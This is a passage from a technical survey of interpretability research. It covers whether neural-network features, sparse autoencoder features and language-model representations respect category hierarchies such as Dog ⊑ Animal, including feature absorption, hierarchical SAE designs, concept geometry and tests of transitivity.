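Rounding the outputs gives enough typical cases to test. Unrounded outputs rarely tie, so the rule would often have applied only to the single photograph with the highest "happiness" output. The average degree of smiling in the typical cases was above 4/5, but 35 of them fell below that level, so here too, looking only at the average would miss individual failures.

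This experiment used model checking, which needs only the activations of the units named in the rule, so it doesn't matter that the theorem about perceptrons doesn't cover ReLU. But the reported rules connect muscle movements, which are inputs, with emotions, which are outputs. None of them involve the 3,600 hidden units, so the results describe the network's behavior and leave open what concepts it uses internally.

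Model checking can miss failures on inputs that are not in the table. In *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation* (2023), Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues tested a smaller network that recognized only happiness. A solver searched all 131,072 combinations of 17 muscle movements, each present or absent. Among the 1,446 combinations that counted as typical happiness, 4 broke the rule that at least one of two particular movements is present. None of the 4 occurred in the data, so model checking on the photographs could not have found them. Alviano and colleagues argue that such exceptions are acceptable if the data represent the real world well and mistakes are not too serious, but that other uses may need stronger guarantees.

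Searching all inputs takes a lot of computation as networks grow. Alviano and colleagues determined how hard the problem is when there are finitely many degrees and no roles. To test T(C) ⊑ D, a program first finds the highest degree that any input can reach in C, then looks for an input at that degree that breaks the rule. Each step involves questions as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and no known method is always fast at that. But the number of these questions needs to grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

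Their improved programs handled knowledge bases equivalent to networks with hundreds of units. The largest search covered 10⁸⁰ input combinations, from 80 inputs with ten possible values each. They ran these tests on synthetic knowledge bases, not on trained networks. *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality*, a January 2024 journal article by Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, brings together model checking and the search over all inputs.

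Model checking could be extended to the hidden layers of other kinds of network, since it needs only activations on a common scale. The translation into a knowledge base is harder to extend, and Alviano and colleagues present it only for multilayer perceptrons. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another, which a rule with a fixed weight can't express.

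## Do sparse autoencoder features respect kind and superkind?

The translation into a knowledge base doesn't extend to transformers, so an auditor of a language model needs another source of concepts. SAEs supply thousands of features. But anything that belongs to a kind (dogs) should also belong to its superkind (animals), and ordinary SAE training tends to produce features that break this basic rule of ontologies.

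### A letter detector that misses "short"

Spelling provides an unusually clear test of this rule because nobody can dispute whether a word starts with S. The word "short" always does, so Short ⊑ StartsWithS has no exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to identify feature absorption, which they named in *A is for Absorption*.

They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with a few words and their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained linear probes on the activations at that last word to identify its first letter, and tested the probes on a held-out fifth of the words. For each letter, they picked the SAE feature whose direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

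No SAE's letter features matched the probes. In one SAE, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe recognized its first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

Feature 1085, the "short" feature, carried the missing information that the word starts with S. It points only slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 normally does, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for S over other letters fell sharply. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that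 matched the probe.

To measure how often this happens, they counted a word as absorbed if the probe recognized its first letter, none of the usual features for that letter fired, and one other feature, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Then

absorption rate = absorbed words / words whose first letter the probe recognizes.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other language models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in SAEs with fewer features active at once. They consider their rate an underestimate because it leaves out words where several features share the absorbed information or where the letter feature still fires weakly.

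"A is for Absorption" distinguishes absorption from *feature splitting*, which is easier to handle. In one SAE, one feature responded to tokens that start with a lowercase l and another to tokens that start with a capital L. An auditor can define StartsWithL as the union of the two. With absorption, the union would also have to include every word-specific feature that fires in place of the first-letter feature, and nobody knows in advance which ones do.

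Ordinary detector noise usually causes some violations for every kind under a superkind, but absorption can stop the general feature from firing on all instances of one kind without affecting the others. Suppose ten kinds of animal have detectors that each fire on 100 pictures, and the "animal" feature fires on all of these pictures except the 100 of dogs. Consistency pooled over the ten axioms is 0.9, which looks like modest noise, but consistency for Dog ⊑ Animal alone is 0. An auditor who uses SAE features should therefore report each axiom separately.

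### Why training silences the general feature

Chanin and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that absorption lowers the quantity that SAE training minimizes. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1, with p standing for "animal" and c for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A picture of a dog then has the activation vector p + c, and a picture of any other animal has p. Let δ be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the "dog" feature has taken over the "animal" feature's work:

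- The "animal" feature has direction p. Its activation is 1 on other animals and 1 − δ on dogs.
- The "dog" feature has direction c + δp. Its activation is 1 on dogs and 0 on other animals.

On a dog, the SAE's reconstruction is

(1 − δ)·p + 1·(c + δp) = p + c,

which is perfect whatever δ is. The two activations add up to 2 − δ, so the average sparsity penalty is proportional to

P(dog) × (2 − δ) + P(other animal).

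This falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, when the "animal" feature is silent on every dog.

The proof lets the "dog" direction grow longer as it absorbs p. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) analyzes the standard objective, in which every direction must have length 1. The "dog" activation then has to rise to √(1 + δ²) to compensate, so absorption still lowers the total activation on a dog, but only from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

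Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction with a tiny artificial data set of four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and recovered the other two.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied a little, its feature still fired on inputs that contained both concepts at full strength, but its activation was only 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the general concept occurred alone. When the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75, its feature did not fire. In another test, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation on inputs with both was 0.67. An auditor using a cut-off of 0.5 would report a violation at 0.22 but not at 0.67,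 although absorption weakened both activations.

The algebra also suggests a repair. The whole reconstruction of a dog contains exactly one unit of p whatever the value of δ, because the "animal" feature contributes 1 − δ and the "dog" feature contributes δ. An auditor could therefore measure the amount of the "animal" direction in the whole reconstruction, instead of reading the "animal" feature alone. This is a linear probe whose direction comes from the SAE, so the auditor would need to measure its error rate, as with any other probe.

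A penalty on activations may not be the only cause. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study a loss that contains only the reconstruction error. Sparsity comes instead from the function that determines which features fire. They assume that activations are sums of concept directions, that each concept is rarely present, and that a parent concept is present exactly when at least one of its sub-concepts is. They also approximate the loss by considering inputs that contain one concept at a time.

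Suppose an encoder can have one feature per parent concept, which fires for exactly that parent's sub-concepts. Tang and colleagues prove that, for every parent, another possible encoder has a separate feature for at least one sub-concept, and the parent's feature fires only for the rest. In their example, one feature fires for border collies and the "dog" feature fires for every other breed. They show in a companion theorem that such arrangements correspond to points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, so training can get stuck there.

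These theorems show that absorption is possible whenever concepts form a hierarchy, but they don't predict how often it occurs. The accompanying experiments measured how many known concept directions SAEs recover, not the rate of absorption.

### When the specific features disappear instead

A dictionary can also lose the specific features and keep the general one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when this lowers the SAE's total loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty λ for each active feature. The paper gives each specific concept, such as "apple" or "pear", a direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the direction shared by all fruit, rᵢ is what distinguishes fruit i, and α is the size of the difference. The vectors v and rᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

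Suppose an input contains k kinds of fruit. With a feature for each kind, the SAE reconstructs the input perfectly and pays λk. With only a "fruit" feature, it pays λ for the feature and α²k for the lost differences. The "fruit" feature alone is at least as cheap if λ + α²k ≤ λk, which gives the boundary

λ = α²k / (k − 1).

If α is 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two kinds of fruit and 0.33 for four. There is no boundary for a single kind, because one "apple" feature gives a loss of λ and the "fruit" feature gives λ + α². The formula therefore applies only to inputs that contain several kinds, not to a photograph of one terrier.

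Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, but they state that their formula does not predict the first-letter kind. The two kinds of absorption also affect an audit differently. An axiom fails when "short" takes over from "starts with S", whereas merging "apple" and "pear" into "fruit" leaves no "apple" feature, so nobody can test Apple ⊑ Fruit or the rule that no apple is a pear.

In simulations with 30 combinations of family size and α², the switch occurred within 5.3% of the predicted sparsity penalty. This check compared the losses of the two strategies directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. SAEs trained on the same kind of data came close to the predicted switch in 12 of 16 cases.

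The evidence from a real network is less direct. Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for 50 families of nouns from WordNet in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and compared how well the SAE's dictionary represented each family's shared direction and its individual members. As predicted, families with a higher boundary had dictionaries that favored the shared direction less, with correlations of −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. The correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 on new families, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce these results.

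These correlations control for family size, which leaves mostly α² to explain the differences in the boundary. The correlations therefore barely test the factor k/(k − 1), which makes the formula distinctive. The test that Zhang and colleagues registered in advance failed; the correlation was +0.41, but their plan required −0.6 or lower. They developed the new measure after this failure but fixed it before scoring the new families.

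### Seven requirements for a hierarchy of features

The first-letter studies check one known rule at a time. Grandien and colleagues instead consider the case where nobody has written down the correct hierarchy of SAE features. They set out seven requirements that any hierarchy should satisfy, and a measure for each.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another |
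| Hierarchical abstractness | share of parent–child pairs in which the child's inputs are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | how similar the inputs of a parent's different children are |
| Activation implication | how often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | how often the parent's activation is at least as high as the child's when both are active |
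| Frequent refinement | how often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | whether the parent's activation rises with that of its most active child |

For a parent p and child c, let a be a feature's activation and let A be 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. The measures closest to subsumption are

implication = P(A_p = 1 | A_c = 1)

dominance = P(a_p ≥ a_c | A_p = 1 and A_c = 1).

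Implication is the earlier consistency measure applied to a single pair. Dominance measures how often two active features would obey the subsumption at every shared cut-off, but only if their scales are comparable, which SAE training doesn't guarantee. Grandien and colleagues require dominance to hold on average rather than on every input, because they expect reasonable exceptions. For example, a network may be more certain that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

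The last measure detects *soft absorption*, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Suppose a child's activations on three pictures are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the parent's are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Implication is a perfect 1 because the parent is always active, so an audit that only checked whether activations were above zero would miss the problem. But dominance is 2/3, and the correlation is −1.

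Grandien and colleagues tested the structural measures on ImageNet's human-made class hierarchy. In 94% of parent-child pairs, the child's pictures were more alike than the parent's, as hoped. Sibling similarity needs a baseline because the score for two random features depends on the model. With an ordinary SAE, that score is about 0.6 on CLIP but only 0.03 on DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without text.

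### What six types of SAE learned

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a recent Google model that handles pictures and text. Each SAE had about 6,140 features, of which the researchers counted at most 64 as active on any input. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 pictures to find parent–child pairs and another 500,000 to score them. For Gemma, they used fewer pictures but divided each into 280 patches.

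In most of these SAEs, no features are marked as parents. For those, the researchers linked one feature to another as its parent if the first was active in at least 90% of the cases where the second was, giving more weight to cases where the second was strongly active. They then removed small isolated groups, features with very many children, and redundant links. The table shows the resulting graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. A graph of depth 2 has parents and children but no grandchildren.

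| SAE type | Distinguishing design | Features in graph | Greatest depth | Features at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the 64 strongest features | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | groups of features with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | adds features one at a time to explain what remains | 0 | none | 0 |
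| H-SAE | a fixed tree of parents and children | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

ActMSAE also produced the deepest graphs on the other two networks, with 6.3 levels on DINOv2 and 4.7 on Gemma. Some of this depth may come from near-duplicate features, which satisfy activation implication almost perfectly in both directions without forming a hierarchy. On CLIP, about 1,700 of ActMSAE's features overlap so much with a sibling that the two are active together in more than half the cases where either is active. The difference in abstractness between parents and children also shrinks at the deeper levels.

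The graph construction partly guarantees a high implication score, because a pair enters a graph only if the parent is nearly always active when the child is. Scoring the pairs on new pictures tests whether the pattern is stable, but it doesn't measure how often absorption has destroyed a relation. If "dog" had completely absorbed "animal", the pair would fall below the 90% threshold and never be scored. For the TopK SAE, about two-thirds of features are missing from the graph, and nobody knows how many of them lost their parents this way.

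Grandien and colleagues also tried finding pairs by the similarity of their activations, and implication scores were much lower. This method also produced a graph for MP-SAE, in which the parent was active in only 12% of the cases where the child was active. When both were active, the parent's activation was at least as high as the child's 94% of the time, a figure that would make the hierarchy look good if reported alone.

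The TopK SAE's features grouped sensibly by meaning, but the strengths of parent and child features were often inconsistent, and parents frequently fired without any child. ActMSAE did better on co-activation. ArchMSAE learned mostly abstract features with no clear order from general to specific. H-SAE's design made children fire regularly with their parents, but the children were usually less specific than the parents, and many had no recognizable meaning.

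Soft absorption affected every type of SAE that produced a graph. On average, parents' activations rose with their children's, but each type had a substantial number of parents whose activations fell as their children's rose.

Some of the hierarchies also differ from what people would expect in an ontology. One ActMSAE feature for birds also covered angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. A chicken feature below it had roosters, hens and eggs as children. A hen is a chicken, but an egg in a carton isn't, so this hierarchy mixes subsumption with looser associations. The "pool" group included both swimming pools and billiards, and the billiards feature had two subcategories. Another group, automatically named "asheville", was mainly about birds in an open sky but also covered plants and pictures of the moon.

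### Remedies and their costs

Better co-activation doesn't guarantee a better hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another feature, which fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", is active only when the time feature is at least weakly active, so by co-activation alone it would count as a perfect child of the time feature. The paper also describes a feature with no discernible meaning that fired on 20% of all tokens and so appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features.

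They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction d* of the child's concept, then compute

score = min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent),

where d_child and d_parent are the two features' directions in the dictionary. The score is high only if both features help to reconstruct the child's concept. The time feature fails this test for political words.

The main remedies change how the SAE learns. *Matryoshka* SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, have to reconstruct the input several times. Some use nested dictionaries, where a small set of features must reconstruct the input on its own. If that set contains "animal" but not "dog", "animal" has to fire on dogs because no more specific feature can take its place. ActMSAE and ArchMSAE are both Matryoshka designs.

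*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-SAE, which attaches a small SAE to each general feature and runs it only when that feature is active. In an example from Gemma 2 2B, a feature for marriage has more specific features for divorce and engagement. Tree SAE also lets a child feature fire only when its parent does, but it can have several layers and can move inactive children to other parents during training. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with groups of directions. One group can represent all the months of the year, and it counts only once toward sparsity, so training no longer favors splitting months into many separate features.

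| Remedy | What it improved | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | less absorption than TopK in GPT-2 small; deeper hierarchies with nested sparsity | soft absorption; near-duplicates or mostly abstract features |
| H-SAE | better reconstruction than TopK in Gemma 2 2B | on pictures, children without clear meaning |
| Tree SAE | about as little absorption as Matryoshka in GPT-2 small; more coherent pairs | many features that never fire; some unrelated pairs remain |
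| Groups of directions | less absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B | worse reconstruction in GPT-2 |

Muchane and colleagues found that H-SAE learned meaningful hierarchies in text, while Grandien and colleagues found almost none in pictures. The two groups used different networks and data, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a design that works on one kind of network may fail on another. ActMSAE and H-SAE also reconstructed less accurately than TopK, and the gap was larger on DINOv2 than on CLIP. On CLIP, TopK left 11.0% of the variance unexplained, ActMSAE 11.2% and H-SAE 11.5%. On DINOv2, the figures were 20.3%, 23.2% and 26.5%.

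Cao and colleagues found that Tree SAE produced more genuine parent–child pairs than Matryoshka, TopK or MP-SAE. They judged the pairs by co-activation and the condition above, and they had designed Tree SAE to satisfy both, so its lead is not surprising. Some of its pairs still failed, which is more informative.

H-SAE and Tree SAE also make auditing harder because they enforce the rule an auditor would want to test. If "dog" can fire only when "animal" does, Dog ⊑ Animal holds on every input, even if the network has no concept of an animal. When "animal" wrongly fails to fire on a dog, the SAE blocks "dog" too, so the auditor sees no violation. Only labelled pictures or a separate probe would reveal the error. A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption but doesn't force any particular pair of features to follow the rule, so its features can still fail the test.

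### Does the fault lie in the model?

In the first-letter case, the violation of Short ⊑ StartsWithS comes from the SAE. A probe can recover from Gemma's activations that "short" starts with S, and the model uses this information when it answers.

The evidence from pictures also suggests that the SAE causes most of the difficulty, but less directly. From the same CLIP activations, one type of SAE produced no hierarchy and another produced one with more than five levels. The differences between SAE types were broadly similar across CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma. Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE training is the main cause, provided that the network's activations contain enough information. Unlike Chanin and colleagues, they did not change activations to see what the networks themselves rely on.

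SAEs can break rules even without absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a TopK SAE can switch off a feature with a positive score because other features score higher. In a picture with many objects, "animal" could drop out of the top 64 while "dog" stays in.

In their geometric description, each feature in a ReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Unless the boundaries for "dog" and "animal" are parallel, some region lies on the "dog" side of one and outside the "animal" side of the other. Dog ⊑ Animal can then hold only because none of the auditor's inputs land in that region. New pictures could break the rule even if the network and the SAE stay the same.

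Absorption can't explain groupings such as angels with birds, because it can only stop general features from firing, not make them fire on extra things. Grandien and colleagues attribute the "pool" group to CLIP's training on language, which one could test by looking for the same group in SAEs trained on DINOv2. If billiard tables and swimming pools still shared a feature there, the English word "pool" couldn't be the reason.

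An auditor who finds an SAE's "dog" feature active and its "animal" feature inactive on the same input should therefore suspect a fault in the SAE before one in the network. The violation is evidence about the network only if a separate probe for "animal", trained on the same layer and accurate on other animals, also fails on those inputs.

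## Do language models keep their categories consistent?

SAE training can break a hierarchy that holds in a language model's own activations, as it did with "short" and the letter S. Other researchers have looked for hierarchies in a model's vectors without using an SAE, or have asked models questions about categories and checked whether the answers were consistent. The relationships found in the vectors don't always match the ones in the answers.

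### Hierarchies as right angles

A language model predicts the next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A larger dot product makes the token more probable. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how categories are arranged among the token vectors. They treat a category as a set of words, so "mammal" contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One category is subordinate to another if its words are a subset of the other's, which is subsumption with words as the domain.

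Their argument starts with what a direction for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the text's vector should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between mammals and birds, since otherwise the direction would partly be about mammals. It follows that all animal words have the same dot product with the animal vector, and that all other words have a dot product of zero. "Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog" is. From this they derive

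v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a step at right angles to it. For example, if the animal vector were (2, 0), mammal could be (2, 3) and bird (2, −3). Three alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a triangle, and larger sets form *polytopes*, the equivalent shapes with more corners. The step is at right angles to the animal vector only after *whitening*, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions.

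Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words, then projected the remaining words and random words onto it, scaled so that members should score 1 and other words 0. For most categories, held-out members scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0. A category's vector can therefore identify members that weren't used to estimate it.

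They also calculated the effect of adding the direction that leads from "plant" to "animal". The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptiles over mammals fell by only 0.06. But the change for reptiles over mammals had a standard deviation of 1.2, so adding the direction still shifted the odds between particular reptiles and particular mammals. The two concepts are therefore independent on average, but only roughly independent for individual words.

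### How much do right angles show?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories that should not show this pattern. The directions for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories filled with unrelated objects were also at right angles, as were animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained token vectors. The nonsense categories and the random vectors also produced polytopes.

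Much of this follows from the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02, and almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Whitening strengthens the effect because it pushes the token vectors apart.

Park and colleagues themselves show that one set of words containing another is enough to produce the result. Suppose the word vectors are random and at right angles to one another, each with squared length L. The parent vector is the average over N words, and the child vector is the average over some of those words. Then

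parent · parent = L/N and child · parent = L/N,

so parent · (child − parent) = 0, whatever the words mean. The child category could be "dog, sandwich, running".

To break this connection, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child then fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones, which answers part of the objection. The vectors of real animal words plausibly share a component, so it matters little which words a sample leaves out.

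A model's vectors can also form a hierarchy without any mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other in text more often. They prove that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in the hierarchy, the main directions in which word vectors vary will separate broad branches first and finer branches later. In their example, the second direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in both Gemma 2B and word2vec, a much simpler system that learns only from co-occurrence.

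"Dog" appears near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" appears near "dog", so a single pair's co-occurrence can't show which word is more general, and subsumption depends on that. For an auditor, the projections of held-out words are more useful than the angles, because a low score for a particular animal word on the "animal" vector would be a violation the auditor could investigate.

### Attributes, half-spaces and lattices

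In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) builds categories from attributes instead of from lists of members. The approach comes from *formal concept analysis*, which starts with a table of objects and their attributes.

| | Has feathers | Flies | Hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes | no |
| Eagle | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | yes | no | yes |

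A *formal concept* pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The attributes are all those the objects share, and the objects are all those that have every attribute in the set. In this table, the sparrow and the eagle form a formal concept with "has feathers" and "flies". The sparrow alone does not, because the eagle also has both of its attributes. The table's four formal concepts form a *lattice* when ordered by which objects they contain. This means that any two have a *meet*, the largest concept contained in both, and a *join*, the smallest concept that contains both. For example, the meet of the feathered fliers and the feathered hunters is the concept whose only object is the eagle.

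Xiong connects such tables to a language model by giving each attribute m a direction d(m) and a threshold τ(m). An object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d(m) ≥ τ(m).

The points that satisfy this form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of its attributes overlap.

Xiong proves that the resulting concepts form a lattice, but this doesn't show whether the model's categories are coherent. Every table of objects and attributes yields a lattice, including one filled in at random. If the table above gave feathers to a trout and none to the eagle, formal concept analysis would still produce a valid lattice. Xiong acknowledges in the proof that the result is standard once the thresholds have fixed the table. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether the table matches the world, which has to be tested by experiment.

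### What the lattice experiments measured

Xiong tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on five parts of WordNet, from about 1,000 kinds of event to 7,700 kinds of plant. Each kind's vector is an average over its synonyms. WordNet has no list of attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write one for each part and assign the attributes to kinds.

To predict subsumption, Xiong gives each kind A a profile π. The entry π(A, m) measures how far A's vector points in the direction of attribute m, and the whole profile is scaled to length 1. The *soft inclusion* of A in B is then

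[ sum over m of φ(π(B, m)) × σ(π(A, m)) ] / [ sum over m of φ(π(B, m)) ],

where φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) and σ is the sigmoid. This is a weighted average of how strongly A has each attribute, with most weight on the attributes that are strong in B. If "bird" is strong on feathers, "eagle" needs to be strong on feathers to count as a bird.

The formula gives odd results as a measure of logical inclusion. Suppose there are two attributes and "dog" has the profile (0.8, −0.6). The inclusion of "dog" in "dog" is only 0.60, while something with the profile (1, 0) scores 0.67, higher than "dog" itself. No score can exceed σ(1), or about 0.73. The formula can still rank candidates, but one can't read its scores as degrees of truth.

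The table gives the range of F1 scores, in percent, across the three models.

| Domain | Attributes | Subsumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 81.8–83.2 | 72.1–77.1 |
| Plants | 81.7–83.2 | 57.1–71.4 |
| Food | 78.2–80.1 | 62.0–75.6 |
| Events | 69.7–71.5 | 61.8–68.3 |
| Cognition | 74.1–75.4 | 61.1–69.6 |

Random directions scored about 45 to 50 on attributes, so the vectors clearly contain information about them. Xiong's method also beat a simpler one based on category averages everywhere except on plant subsumptions in Mistral, where the simpler method scored 60.5 and Xiong's 57.1. In tests of Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, size helped modestly with animals, plants and food, but much more with events and cognition.

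The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o mislabeled an animal, a model whose vectors were correct would lose points, and a mistake both models made would count as correct. The subsumption scores are more reliable in this respect because the correct answers come from WordNet, which people wrote. But an F1 of 77 on separate pairs doesn't show that the predicted subsumptions form an order, since they could include "dogs are canines" and "canines are mammals" but not "dogs are mammals".

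### The meet of a horse and a zebra

The evidence is weakest for exclusion. No horse is a zebra, so a careful ontology would state that the intersection, or meet, of the two concepts is empty (Horse ⊓ Zebra ⊑ ⊥). Xiong calculates the meet by taking the smaller of the two profile entries for each attribute, as in Gödel's fuzzy "and", and then lists the closest terms. The ten terms listed for horse and zebra were all words for horses, starting with horse, pony, stallion, mare and foal. The terms for eagle and falcon included hawk and osprey, and those for carrot and parsnip included radish and beet.

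Xiong reads these as sensible refinements, but a hawk is neither an eagle nor a falcon. The terms are simply close to both inputs. Some of the joins have the same problem. The join of horse and zebra should contain only broader categories, but it includes "stallion" as well as "equid" and "ungulate". The join of sparrow and robin includes "beak" and "nest".

Part of the trouble is that a ranking always has a top entry, so the method has no way to return "nothing". The half-spaces have a deeper limitation. Suppose the attribute directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. That is plausible for 100 animal attributes in a space with thousands of dimensions. Then the equations

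v · d(m) = τ(m) + 1, for every attribute m,

always have a solution. Some point is therefore on the positive side of every boundary at once, and even "has gills, has hooves and lays eggs" describes a region with room in it. Xiong's definition lists only the attributes that a concept has. To keep zebras out of the horse region, it would also need attributes that horses lack, such as stripes.

The numerical test of meets and joins does not show how the method handles disjoint categories, such as Dog and Cat (Dog ⊓ Cat ⊑ ⊥). Xiong sampled 200 pairs per domain, but only pairs that share at least one more specific kind in WordNet, so that a correct meet existed, which excluded disjoint pairs. The method beat both baselines on the sampled pairs.

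### Does "is a kind of" chain?

If one set of inputs lies entirely within a second, and the second lies entirely within a third, then the first must lie within the third. A system that judges pairs of words is not guaranteed to follow this rule. It can accept that robins are birds and that birds are animals, and still reject that robins are animals.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests, most of which used BERT, a language model from 2018. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2020 that a probe for "is a kind of" was less than 60% accurate when neither word had appeared in its training, but over 90% accurate when only the more general word was new. The probe had evidently learned a good deal about particular words. In 2022, Lin and Ng looked at chains where their probe had correctly classified A as a kind of B and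 B as a kind of C. In about one chain in five, it failed to classify A as a kind of C, which logically follows.

Even that figure may be flattering, because the probe's training data included indirect pairs such as "robin" and "animal" along with direct ones. Cao and colleagues trained their probes on direct pairs only and kept the words in the training and test sets separate. Their probe scores a relation r between words with vectors x and y as

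score = xᵀ W(r) y,

where W(r) is a learned matrix. It then chooses among six relations and "unrelated". Nothing in this formula forces the relation to chain, so the test can fail.

They took nouns from texts in which people had marked the meaning of each word, and tested more than 40,000 pairs of meanings two to nine steps apart in WordNet. To remove what a probe could learn from the labels alone, they subtracted the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors. A score of 0 means the probe did no better with the language model's vectors than with random ones. The table shows the scores for one direction of the relation, from a word to its more general kinds.

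| Model | Direct pairs | Indirect pairs, averaged over distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA 8B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| fastText | 0.12 | −0.06 |

LLaDA generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds, and fastText gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The two columns are only roughly comparable because they use different test sets. Scores fell steadily with distance. Llama's scores stayed above 0.10 up to six steps and dropped below zero at nine.

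Cao and colleagues also tested whether swapping the two words reverses the predicted relation, as it should. After the same correction, Llama scored 0.18 on this test for general kinds, and no other model tested did better. So the probes were poor at telling "a robin is a bird" from "a bird is a robin".

A probe trained only on direct pairs may learn to detect a single step up the hierarchy, and "robin" and "animal" are further apart than any pair in its training data. The low scores show that a pattern fitted to single steps doesn't extend to longer ones. Llama may still represent longer steps in some other way, so the scores don't show that it lacks the information that robins are animals. The simplest way to find out what it can do with longer steps is to ask it about them.

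### Checking the answers

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, asked yes-or-no questions about written descriptions of scenes. If a description mentions a dog, for instance, the model has to answer questions about a dog, a canine, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. Each question also has four versions with a wrong category, such as a fruit, and the model gets credit only if it answers all five versions correctly. *Hierarchical consistency* is then

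(questions answered correctly at every level of the chain) / (all original questions).

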